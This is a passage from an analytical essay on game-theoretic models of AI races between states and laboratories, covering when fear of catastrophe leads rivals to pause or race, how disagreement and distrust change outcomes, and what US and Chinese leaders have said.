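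The fourth outcome, Subversion, occurs only when one state has a clear lead. If Δ is 0.2, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time when both states make the same choice, and 62 per cent of the time even if it pauses and the laggard races. When *C* is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Below that range both race, and above it both pause. A large lead therefore makes the leader more willing to be careful, but also gives the laggard a reason to exploit that caution.

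The next table applies the published formulas to two equal states under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | A joint pause is stable above *C* = | A joint race is stable below *C* = |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Smaller prize (*W* = 0.7) | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk | 2.93 | 5.16 |

Restraint is easier when the prize is smaller or the outcome is uncertain, because a state that cannot be confident of winning by speed gives up less when it pauses. The effect of a lower risk is harder to interpret because the model uses the same number for the danger a racer accepts and the speed it gains, so a racer that takes less risk also has a smaller advantage. The results are therefore sensitive to the 15 per cent figure. Roussel and colleagues chose it with surveys of AI researchers in mind, but that number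 does not appear in any of the surveys they cite.

### Racing past what safety research can handle

Fudenberg and Koh also find a range in which fear is strong enough to rule out permanent racing. In their model, two profit-maximising firms develop AI at a top speed of 1, while the safety threshold rises at speed *g*. Pacing means advancing at the same speed as the threshold, which keeps the risk at zero.

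A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. The danger of racing is summarised by an effective hazard, λ, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold just as unattractive as it really is. The results are:

- If λ < (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
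- If λ > (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

The two cutoffs differ because one applies to both firms slowing down together and the other to one firm slowing down while its rival races. If both firms race instead of pacing, capabilities grow faster by 1 − *g*, but each firm loses part of the benefit to its rival's progress. Joint racing therefore adds only (1 − *g*)(α − β) to profit growth, and a fairly low hazard is enough to make joint pacing better. A firm whose rival will race anyway suffers from the rival's progress whatever it does. By keeping up, it gains the full (1 − *g*)α, so it takes a higher hazard to make it slow down.

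With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In an example from the paper with these values and an effective hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer pacing. But a firm that starts slightly ahead does not slow down while its rival keeps racing, because it would lose its lead and gain only a short period of safety. It would earn 0.3396 per unit of initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing at once.

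Above the upper cutoff, the leading firm gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never stops racing. The risk depends on the most advanced system, which belongs to the leader, so the leader can keep everyone safe until the rival catches up. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader must wait while the follower races to catch up, and then both advance at the speed of safety.

Restraint is also harder when firms can hide their progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm deploys its systems a fixed delay after developing them internally, and its rival sees them only then. If the delay is *L*, a firm can race in secret for that long and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the other responds.

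If the hazard is too low, pacing fails however short the delay. If the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any delay. In between, if the hazard also stays below the upper cutoff however far AI outruns safety, pacing survives only up to a critical delay. For the values above, with a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.7, their formula gives a critical delay of 0.20 units of time. Raising the hazard to 0.9 increases it to 0.61, so firms that are more afraid can tolerate secrecy that lasts about three times as long.

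Fudenberg and Koh suggest putting outside evaluators inside the laboratories to shorten the delay. In the model, the only losses from a disaster are the firms' own profits. Restraint would be easier if the firms also cared about everyone else's losses, as a government might.

### Tan's argument that the size of the catastrophe cancels out

Tan draws a much bleaker conclusion from the fact that a shared loss cancels when a state compares leading with following. His two states are close to deploying an AGI worth *V*, at a cost of *I*. As before, it is safe with probability π, and otherwise both states lose *D*. If it is safe, the leader keeps a share 1 − *S* of the value and the follower gets *S*. The leader's expected payoff is

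(1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and the follower's is

*S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

Setting the two equal removes the expected loss, (1 − π)*D*, and gives the preemption threshold, the value above which a state would rather deploy than let its rival do so:

*V*ₚ = *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π).

The survival threshold is the value above which the leader's own payoff is positive. The loss does not cancel here, because Tan compares leading with zero:

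*V*ₛ = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π).

Tan calls the range between these thresholds the suicide region, where a state deploys first even though it expects to lose by doing so. Suppose that *I* is 10, π is 0.8 and the winner takes everything, so that *S* is 0. The preemption threshold is then 12.5 regardless of the loss, while the survival threshold rises from 22.5 to 37.5 as the loss rises from 40 to 100.

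If the system is worth 20 and a catastrophe means a loss of 40, a state gets −2 from leading and −8 from following. If the loss rises to 100, it gets −14 from leading and −20 from following. Leading is better by 6 in both cases, so the larger catastrophe makes both states worse off without making either more careful.

Tan concludes that the suicide region grows with the size of the catastrophe. This is right, but the paper prints the sign the wrong way round. It says that *V*ₚ − *V*ₛ increases with *D*, when the gap that widens is *V*ₛ − *V*ₚ. In the example it goes from 10 to 25. The printed condition for the region to exist is also wrong, since it contains *V*, which appears in neither threshold. The correct condition is

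*D* > *IS*/((1 − 2*S*)(1 − π)),

so in a winner-takes-all race any positive loss is enough. Neither slip affects the cancellation.

Losses that fall on only one side still matter. A penalty of 20 that only the deploying state pays if its system fails would raise the preemption threshold from 12.5 to 17.5. The penalty would have to be twice the shared loss to make a state wait until deployment is worthwhile for the two states combined. Tan admits that nobody could put up that much money, but he thinks a smaller deposit would help. It is also hard to see who could collect it from a great power.

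His other remedy is to share the prize. If the loss is 40, guaranteeing the follower 31 per cent of the value would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two states combined. The required share rises towards one half as the loss grows.

### Why the models disagree

Tan attributes the conflict with the RAND study to timing, since Abraham and colleagues look at states that have not yet started to race and he looks at states that are already racing. But the same cancellation occurs in the RAND game. A state whose rival is racing gets 60 − *c* by racing and 44 − *c* by holding back, so racing is better by 16 whatever the value of *c*. In both models, a state that is certain its rival will race does better by racing too.

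They differ because Tan compares leading only with following. In his example, with a system worth 20 and a loss of 40, the leader gets −2 and the follower gets −8, but both would get 0 if neither deployed. This makes it a coordination game, in which each state would wait if it were sure the other would, and deploy otherwise.

The same is true throughout Tan's suicide region. Above the survival threshold, a state gains by deploying even if its rival would have waited. A larger loss raises that threshold, so both states would keep an agreement to wait over a wider range of values. Tan's result that the region grows with the danger is therefore partly good news, if the states have a way to make such an agreement.

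Tan allows for something like this. If reliable monitoring shows that a rival cannot deploy for a long time, he expects the leader to stop worrying about preemption and weigh the danger again. But he also expects monitoring to backfire near the end of the race, when a laggard that sees the leader about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, seeing the rival's progress sooner only makes restraint easier to sustain. The models differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can always respond by speeding up, while Tan's race ends with a single deployment, after which the loser cannot respond.

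Fear can also restrain a state without any agreement, provided its own restraint lowers the risk. In the RAND game, the risk of catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by the same amount whether one state races or both do, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose instead that it lowers each payoff by 60 if one races and 80 if both do. Against a racing rival, a state now gets 60 − 80 = −20 by racing and 44 − 60 = −16 by holding back, so it holds back. The rival then does better to stop as well, since it gets 16 by racing alone and 60 if both hold back, so the only stable outcome is for both to hold back.

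Fear of catastrophe stops a second state from racing only if its racing would add more danger than *G*. If one racer already creates nearly all the danger, the other state has little reason to stop, even if the catastrophe would be terrible. The same logic explains why Roussel and colleagues, and Fudenberg and Koh, find conditions under which both sides hold back without trusting each other. Tan rules this out by assuming that every deployment has the same chance of success, except in an extension where states trust their own safety work more than their rival's.

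Fear of a shared catastrophe therefore keeps a state from racing if joint restraint is feasible, or if holding back alone reduces the chance of disaster enough. Supporters of racing have reasons to doubt both conditions. Aschenbrenner thinks any agreement would be too easy to break. Others argue that safety researchers learn most from the most capable systems, and may need those systems to do some of the research, so slowing AI development would also slow safety research. If they are right, a pause improves safety much less than it does in these models.

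### Whether coming first is worth as much as states think

Lowering the racing gain also makes restraint easier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that governments may be overestimating this gain. The case for racing usually assumes that AGI would provide a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its owner could take control over everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner could dominate the losers in this way.

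A smaller prize can make joint restraint stable even if nobody becomes more afraid. In the RAND example with *c* at 10, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma because *G* is 16. If they value coming first at 40 more than coming second, instead of 80, *G* falls to 8 and joint restraint becomes stable with *c* still at 10.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a belief in total victory makes racing more dangerous for the likely winner, because a state that expects its rival to gain control over it has a reason to start a war before that happens. They accept that racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible. They add that a state's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race.

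The best reply is that AI may soon speed up AI research. Each improvement would then help to produce the next, a process called an intelligence explosion, and a lead of a few months might grow into an overwhelming economic and military advantage. On this view *A* − *B* is enormous, and so is *G*. But this holds only if the leader can turn its advantage into lasting control before the laggard goes through the same explosion a few months later. A very fast explosion would also leave less time for safety checks, so it could raise *c* along with *G*, and the larger prize may still not outweigh the danger.

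States may also race for an advantage that isn't decisive. The RAND condition requires only that *G* be greater than *c*, and a state that sees little danger may race for an ordinary economic or military lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI progress would bring large benefits even without world domination, but they don't count competition for those benefits as a race to AGI, because the loser could still catch up.

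In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of a race comes from the prize. In the model, three laboratories race through a period of rapid progress, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months, with an assumed 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served the laboratories' joint interest would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the risk to 4.1 per cent.

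The laboratories go too fast because each wants to win the prize and each counts only its own share of the danger it creates. Removing the prize first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, or 69 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent. These figures depend on which of the two causes is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the gap in the first case and 44 per cent in the second.

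These percentages are weak evidence about real laboratories. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research, then sets competition for the prize at whatever strength makes them choose that share. Gan therefore attributes to the prize any speed that the other forces in the model cannot explain.

Gan also considers what happens when one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone. Its rivals slow down only partway, and the industry gets much less safety than it would if the same rule bound all three laboratories.

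## What happens when rival states disagree about the danger

Few models allow rival states to hold different beliefs about the danger. Roussel and colleagues only conjecture that differences in the states' beliefs about the harm, and how much each state knows about the other's beliefs, would affect whether a pause is rational. Tan leaves for future research the case where rivals expect different losses.

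Abraham and colleagues do not model unequal beliefs either, but their RAND game is simple enough to extend to that case by hand. The unpublished extension below uses the game's payoffs and the same invented numbers as before.

### One sceptical state and one worried state

The racing gain *G* is again 16. The sceptical state believes a race would cause each side a loss of 10, while the worried state believes the loss would be 60. For now, each knows what the other believes.

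| What the two states do | Worried state expects | Sceptical state expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| Only the sceptical state races | −16 | 66 |
| Only the worried state races | 16 | 34 |
| Both race | 0 | 50 |

The sceptical state races whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the sceptical state gets 66 by racing and 60 by holding back. If the rival races, it gets 50 by racing and 34 by holding back. The worried state can predict that its rival will race. It would then get 0 by racing and −16 by holding back, so it races too, although it would have got 60 if both had held back.

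By its own estimate, the sceptical state would also gain from joint restraint, which would give it 60 instead of the 50 it gets from the race. Both governments would therefore sign an enforceable treaty. Without enforcement, the sceptical state would break the treaty to earn an extra 6. The worried state could prevent this by paying it more than 6 on the condition that it holds back. Both would then keep to the treaty, and the worried state would come out ahead as long as it paid less than 60. Stafford and Trager's technology-sharing bargain is a payment of this kind.

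Whether both estimates fall on the same side of the switching point, 16, matters more than how far apart they are. If one state puts the cost at 20 and the other at 200, they disagree tenfold, but both estimates are above 16 and the states could keep up joint restraint. If the estimates are 15 and 17, the state at 15 will race and the other will follow.

If the states choose again in every round, a sceptical state may hold back for a while, because the loss from racing then only has to exceed *G* multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in the next round. Once that chance passes 62.5 per cent, the sceptical state would rather race, while the worried state would still wait.

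If both states can foresee when the race will start, restraint may collapse much earlier. The sceptical state knows that the race will start in a certain round anyway, so it need not fear retaliation for starting one round sooner. The same argument then applies to the round before, and so on back to the present. Abraham and colleagues mention this backward reasoning for a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, but here one sceptical player is enough to trigger it.

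### Why it matters how the risks add up

In the RAND game, a second racer does not add to the danger. If it did, the worried state might act differently. Suppose the harm doubles when both states race. The worried state then expects 60 − 120 = −60 from a joint race but still −16 from holding back, so it holds back even though its rival races. The sceptical state, which puts the harm from a joint race at only 20, races whatever the worried state does. It expects 66 from racing alone.

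The worried state has reversed its conduct, although neither state has changed its estimate of the harm a single racer would do. It holds back while its rival races if joining the race would add more than 16 to the harm it expects. An addition of 16 is a 27 per cent increase for a state that expects a harm of 60 from a single racer, and a 160 per cent increase for one that expects 10.

Holding back alone also weakens the worried state's position in negotiations. While both states were racing, the sceptical state expected a payoff of 50 and could have had 60 from a treaty. Once the worried state holds back, the sceptical state expects 66, which is 6 more than a treaty would give it, so it has no reason to want one unless someone compensates it.

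Risks might combine in other ways than doubling. Suppose each racing state has its own independent chance *r* of causing the catastrophe. With two racers the total chance is 2*r* − *r*², so the second racer adds *r*(1 − *r*). If the loss is 100 and *G* is still 16, a state holds back against a racing rival when it puts *r* between 20 and 80 per cent. At 50 per cent it holds back, because racing would add an expected loss of 25. At 90 per cent it sees more danger but races, because it thinks the rival will almost certainly cause the disaster anyway and its own racing would add only 9.

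Roussel and colleagues' formulas give similar results when the two states hold different beliefs. In a winner-takes-all race between equally capable states, a state pauses if it puts the harm above a switching point, which is 1.59 against a rival that pauses and 8.86 against one that races. If a sceptical state puts the harm at 1 and a worried state puts it at 5, both race. If the worried state puts it at 10, it pauses while the sceptical state races. In the published model this outcome, called Subversion, occurs only when one state is ahead, but disagreement can produce it between equals.

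### When the least cautious player sets the level for everyone

In the Vanderbilt University working paper *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) assumes, as in the RAND game, that one reckless player is enough to endanger everybody. Each player chooses, on a sliding scale, how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, which improves that player's chance of winning. But whether a catastrophe happens depends only on whether the loosest player's choice reaches a threshold that nobody knows.

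If there is a catastrophe, every state gets −1. Otherwise the winner gets *v*, the value of victory relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and the others get 0. A state that thinks a catastrophe would be twice as bad has half the *v*, so a worried state has a lower *v* than a sceptical one.

Polborn proves that in any equilibrium where players don't choose at random, they all end up with the same level of restrictions, however different their values of *v*. The player with the loosest restrictions sets the risk for everyone, so a rival with tighter restrictions will relax them to the same level, which improves its chance of winning without adding risk. Only the player with the highest *v* would consider going further, and that player's preferences determine where everyone stops.

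In one of Polborn's examples, the probability of catastrophe rises in a straight line with looseness. For two players, the formula for the safest stable outcome simplifies to

*P* = *mv*/(4 + (2 + *m*)*v*),

where *v* belongs to the less cautious player and *m* is the decisiveness of the contest. Take *m* = 1 and two worried states with *v* at 0.1. The probability of catastrophe is 2.3 per cent. Replace one of them with a sceptical state whose *v* is 0.5, and it rises to 9.1 per cent, exactly what two sceptical states would produce. The remaining worried state now expects −0.045, which is worse than losing the contest and surviving. It still follows the sceptic, because tightening its own restrictions would make it weaker and nobody safer.

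It is also always an equilibrium for all players to drop every restriction, whatever they believe. Even in the safest outcome, the danger grows when the contest is more decisive. With the same two states, raising the decisiveness *m* from 1 to 3 raises the probability of catastrophe from 9.1 to 23 per cent.

Polborn opens with the wartime fear that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, recalled at first thinking it would be better to live under the Nazis than to run any risk of ending mankind. That attitude corresponds to a *v* of zero, and only a player with that value has nothing to gain by following a less cautious rival. But Compton later said he would go ahead unless the chance of disaster was more than about three in a million.

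The players in this model share one belief about where the dangerous level might be, but the argument for matching a looser rival does not depend on that. A state that thinks its rival's level is very dangerous still adds no danger by moving up to it. Two governments with quite different estimates of the danger would therefore also converge, at a level the worried one might consider close to suicidal.

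The result depends on the assumption that the less cautious state alone sets the risk. In a variation not in the paper, the same two states face a risk that depends on the average of their levels, with *m* at 1. The worried state then chooses a level only 27 per cent as high as the sceptic's, because its own caution now makes both states safer. The probability of catastrophe falls from 9.1 to 7.1 per cent.

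A second assumption is that loosening restrictions costs nothing. Polborn discusses the case where players must pay for a higher level, as they would for a larger investment in the dangerous technology. Players with similar values of *v* still end up at the same level, but a player that cares much less about winning may stay at a lower one. The assumption of no cost suits rules about what an AI system may do, since lifting such a rule costs little. It suits building more powerful systems much less well, because that takes enormous amounts of computing power.

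Polborn finds that a contest is most dangerous with two players, as long as no player values victory more than it fears catastrophe. With *v* at 0.1 and *m* at 30, the published formula gives a 42 per cent probability of catastrophe for two players and 21 per cent for ten, because relaxing safety slightly is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. But this comparison keeps the highest *v* fixed, and when states disagree, a newcomer may be the least cautious. In the example with *m* at 1, adding a sceptical state to two worried ones raises the probability from 2.3 to 8.7 per cent. Other models also find that competition among more developers is dangerous. Gan cites a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety towards speed.

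### Whether it is safer to help the worried side

If one rival takes the danger more seriously than the other, an outsider who wants to prevent a catastrophe might try to help that rival win. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study when this would work. Their players buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A player's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. Its safety is

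*s* = *A*·*X*^*a*·*p*^(−*θ*),

where *X* is the computing power it spends on safety and *p* is its performance. *A* is the productivity of safety spending, and *a* measures how quickly safety improves with more computing power. *θ* measures how much harder it is to make a powerful system safe. If *θ* is zero, performance makes no difference to safety, and if it is negative, better systems are also easier to make safe.

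The odds against a disaster are *s* to one, so an *s* of 4 means an 80 per cent chance of safety. The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster, and each player loses *d* if there is one. The players disagree about *A*, and each knows what the other believes. Jensen and colleagues call a player with a low estimate of *A* safety-conscious, because it thinks it has to spend more to be safe.

That label fits only part of the range. According to the formula, all else equal, a lower estimate of *A* leads to more safety spending only if the player thinks a safe outcome is more likely than not. Below even odds, it leads to less spending, because each extra unit of computing power seems to improve safety so little. The state without a rival gives up on safety for the same reason.

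The equations have no exact solution, so Jensen and colleagues look for equilibria by computer. The program starts with an estimate of what each player will spend, calculates each player's best reply to the others, and repeats the calculation with the new amounts until they stop changing. The researchers then ask who should receive a subsidy that halves the price of computing power.

In the main example, a worried player correctly believes that *A* is 10, and an overconfident player believes that it is higher. When only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the worried player is safer if the disagreement is large enough, but helping the overconfident player can be safer if the disagreement is smaller. When each player can cause a disaster whether or not it wins, no amount of disagreement guarantees that helping the worried player is safer.

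The effect of subsidising the more worried player depends on whether only the winner can cause a disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worried player's system is 90 per cent likely to be safe and the overconfident player's is 10 per cent likely. If only the winner can cause a disaster and each wins half the time, the chance of safety is 50 per cent. A subsidy that raises the worried player's chance of winning to 80 per cent raises the chance of safety to 74 per cent. But if either player can cause a disaster whoever wins, both systems must be safe, and the chance of that is 9 per cent with or without the subsidy. This calculation keeps the players' safety levels fixed, whereas in the model a subsidy also changes how both of them spend.

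Given that reaction, the results in the paper's appendix are odd. The players agree about *A* but disagree about *d*, which measures how bad a disaster would be. In one set of examples, one player puts *d* twice as high as the other, and either player can cause a disaster. For one choice of the other parameters, subsidizing the less worried player increases safety more than giving the same subsidy to the more worried one, whatever the value of *θ*. When *A* is ten times as high and both players are half as productive at improving performance, subsidizing the more worried player becomes the safer choice once *θ* is large enough.

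Jensen and colleagues attribute this to how the two players respond to pressure. The less worried player quickly cuts safety when it falls behind, so subsidizing its rival makes it more reckless, and the worried player may not be able to compensate. If the less worried player gets the subsidy instead, it can afford to spend more on safety. The worried player then falls behind, but it doesn't cut its own safety nearly as much as the less worried player would.

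Jensen and colleagues do not prove these results. They solve the model for a limited set of values and accept a claim if it holds in every case. They describe these claims as robust observations about how the model behaves. Their statement that a large enough disagreement about *A* favours the worried player, whatever the other values, therefore rests on the cases they tried. Their computer method is also not guaranteed to find an answer, although they say it works well in practice.

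A subsidy's effect also depends on its size. When players share the same beliefs, making computing power almost free for one of them brings the risk close to zero, because that player can win easily and still pay for safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk. Even the large subsidy would be less reliable if players valued better AI for its own sake as well as for the prize.

No outsider can subsidise one great power against another in this way, though a country that controls the supply of advanced chips can change what they cost its rivals. The main result is a poor basis for export controls, although such a country might well see itself as the worried side and take the result as support for them. The result compares two subsidies and does not cover a rise in one player's costs. It also reliably favours subsidising the worried side only if the rival thinks that safety is close to trivial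 and only the winner can cause a disaster.

### When a state does not know what its rival believes

Jensen and colleagues assume that each player knows exactly what the other believes, but governments have to guess. In the RAND game, a worried state holds back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is below 1 − *G*/*c*. That threshold is 73 per cent for a state that puts the cost *c* at 60, and 20 per cent for one that puts it at 20.

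Two worried states can race because each thinks the other is probably a sceptic. Suppose both put the cost at 60, and each thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the other is sceptical and will race. That is above the 73 per cent threshold for racing, so both race and get 0, when they could have had 60. Neither discovers its mistake by racing, because each sees its rival act as a sceptic would.

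A modest chance that a rival is sceptical can also lead very worried states to race, because they expect mildly worried states to do so. In another invented example, each state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is sceptical, a 45 per cent chance that it is mildly worried and puts the cost at 20, and a 25 per cent chance that it is very worried and puts the cost at 60. A mildly worried state races if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance that its rival will race, and the chance of facing a sceptic alone is 30 per cent. A very worried state can predict this, so it sees a 75 per cent chance that its rival will race. That is just above its own limit of 73 per cent, so it races too. Two very worried states would therefore race against each other even though both would much prefer to stop. If the chance of a sceptic were 15 per cent, both kinds of worried state could hold back.

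Even correct beliefs about the rival may not be enough to prevent a race. Suppose North and South are both very worried, and each knows the other is. If North thinks South believes North is sceptical of the danger, North expects South to race, so it races too. This is why Abraham and colleagues say that cooperation needs common knowledge of the risks, and ways for each country to show that it is keeping to an agreement.

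A worried state can tell its rival that it is worried, but a sceptical state has a reason to say the same thing. If the rival believes the claim and holds back, the sceptical state gets 66 instead of 50. A signal is therefore convincing only if sending it would lose a sceptical state more than this gain of 16. Closing a large data centre for a year might meet this condition, but a speech would not. To send such a signal, a worried state facing another worried state would accept a loss of up to 60, which is the difference between its payoffs from joint restraint and a joint race.

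*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies such signals for a different kind of doubt. In its games, one state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI and knows whether it would use that advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty. The rival does not know and may start a preventive conflict before the advantage arrives, so the leading state wants to signal its restraint. A government can face both kinds of doubt at once, because it may not trust a rival with AI even if that rival shares its fear of losing control of the technology.

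Inspections could help even if states still disagree about the danger, because they show whether a state is racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats arms races as trust dilemmas, another name for the coordination game, and draws on work by Coe and Vaynman to explain why treaties to end them are not more common. They blame a conflict between openness and security, since inspections thorough enough to prove that a state is complying may also expose its military secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* gives little hope for AI arms control in general but more for a treaty limited to superintelligence. States could keep the computers that train the most advanced systems away from those that run military AI, so inspectors would see little beyond the training computers. The paper also argues that the benefits of such a treaty would be large enough for states to accept some exposure.

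States that both fear advanced AI may still be slow to stop developing it if they cannot monitor each other well. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can each stop development for good. If the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. When monitoring is imperfect, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out hoping the other will stop first.

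Better monitoring would help two worried states that had misjudged each other. It would help less if one state really were sceptical of the danger. In the single-round game, the sceptical state would race even under inspection, and the worried state would become more certain that it had to race too.

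## When each side believes it is the safer one

Fear of catastrophe can make a state race harder if it thinks its rival would handle the technology worse. Holding back would leave the most dangerous step to that rival, so the worse the possible catastrophe, the stronger the state's reason to hurry. Tan works this out by extending the model in which a shared loss cancels.

### How distrust lowers the bar for deployment

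In the extension, a state puts the chance that its own AGI would be safe at π_self and the chance that its rival's would be at π_rival. The winner takes everything. As before, *V* is the value of a safe system, *I* the cost of deploying it and *D* the loss that each side suffers in a catastrophe. A state that deploys first expects

π_self·*V* − (1 − π_self)*D* − *I*.

If it lets the rival go first, it gets none of the prize but still bears the risk from the rival's system:

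−(1 − π_rival)*D*.

The loss no longer cancels, because the two chances differ. Subtracting the second payoff from the first gives the gain from leading:

π_self·*V* − *I* + *D*(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It is the expected loss that a state thinks it can prevent by deploying in its rival's place. The state prefers leading to following when the system is worth more than

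(*I* − *D*(π_self − π_rival))/π_self.

The table puts invented values into this formula, with a deployment cost of 10.

| Own chance of safety | Rival's chance of safety | Loss from catastrophe | Leading beats following above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | any | 12.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 100 | any value |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | any | 16.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 40 | 30 |

In the second row, the premium is 40 × 0.2 = 8, which covers most of the deployment cost of 10. When the loss is 100, the premium is 20, twice the cost, so the state would deploy even a worthless system to stop its rival from deploying. In the last row, the state believes its rival is the safer one, so it waits longer than it would if it thought both were equally safe.

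The premium exists only if the rival would otherwise deploy. In the second row, Tan's survival threshold is still 22.5, whatever the state thinks of its rival's engineers, so below that value the state would rather have a reliable agreement to wait.

Suppose now that each state puts its own chance of safety at 0.8 and the other's at 0.6. They cannot each be safer than the other, so at least one is wrong, and both are wrong if they are equally safe. Yet with a loss of 40, both are willing to deploy at 2.5 instead of 12.5.

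A state that hurries because it believes it is safer than its rival can also lose that advantage by hurrying. In Tan's model, the chance of safety grows with research time. If a state needs eight years to reach an 80 per cent chance of safety and the race leaves it only four, it reaches about 55 per cent, below the 60 per cent it expected from its rival. Tan's comparison does not account for this because it holds both chances fixed.

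### Fear of an accident and fear of the victor

A rival might be worse because it is more likely to lose control of its AI, or because it would do more harm with an AI it controlled. The saviour premium covers only loss of control. But suppose a state considers both sides equally safe, at 0.8, and expects to lose 10 if its rival succeeds. Following now adds 0.8 × 10 = 8 to its expected loss, so its bar for deployment also falls to 2.5.

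An improvement in the rival's safety reduces one of these fears and increases the other. If the rival improves its safety from 0.6 to 0.8, the premium disappears, but the expected loss from its victory rises from 6 to 8. A state that mainly fears a Chinese or an American victory will therefore not be much reassured to hear that the other side's engineers are careful.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a Cold War comparison by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that defeat was worse than the risk of nuclear war, and the three suggest that officials might similarly accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

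### What American and Chinese leaders have said

Most American statements about China concern what it would do if it won the AI race. In an essay reported by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) on 26 January, Dario Amodei called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, described its government as an autocracy with a high-tech surveillance state, and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." He named AI companies as the next tier of risk. In May his company, Anthropic, wrote that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI.

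On 12 September Amodei called for slower development and also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei describes projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party as "unpaced", which comes closer to a claim that the rival is less careful.

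President Trump rejected the slowdown two days later. TNOnline's *China*, a Brazilian news report, says he argued that it would benefit China and told the company heads not to kill the golden goose. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump could make these arguments without believing that American AI is safer. By contrast, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that no amount of competitive pressure on America should justify recklessness.

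Chinese officials present their country as the responsible one. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that on 14 September foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered the American company heads by saying that fear-mongering and vicious competition hamper global governance. The next day, he said that China was working to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" and pointed to a new edition of its safety framework, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

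China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, expressed a fear that mirrors Amodei's. The Bulgarian article *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* ("China's double fear of artificial intelligence", Vesti.bg, 2026) describes a paper he published the same month, in which he warned that hostile forces could use AI models outside Chinese control to threaten China's "political security".

These statements fit Tan's model only loosely. Guo and Chen did not claim that American laboratories are more likely to lose control of their systems, and official reassurance is weak evidence of what a government privately believes. The closest match is the competition among American companies. Tan notes that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk have each justified building advanced AI by arguing, in effect, that someone less responsible would otherwise lead, though they cannot all be the safest.

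### When the belief is justified

One state may really be safer than another, perhaps because it spends more on safety research. Tan expects a fuller version of the model to produce such differences. But racing because it believes it is safer makes sense for a state only if it would still be safer when rushing, its rival would deploy, and no workable agreement could stop both.

Giving the same independent evaluators access to both sides' systems would be a good test of which side is more likely to lose control. A state that puts its own chance of safety at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.6 should expect the rival to do worse on the same tests, and should revise its view if that doesn't happen. Incident records are harder to compare. Kumari lists incidents involving the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, but a company that reports more accidents may be looking harder for them or hiding fewer.

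An old estimate of how careful a rival is can also mislead. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern. If so, Americans who judge Chinese laboratories by their past conduct will overestimate the premium.

Justifying the fear of a rival's victory requires evidence about the rival's intentions and power, which safety tests cannot provide. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, and why the United States would still control an AI strong enough to make everything else irrelevant. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a forum post, argues that repression at home does not by itself make a country a threat to others. That objection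 is fair, but it does not show that China would use a decisive lead peacefully.

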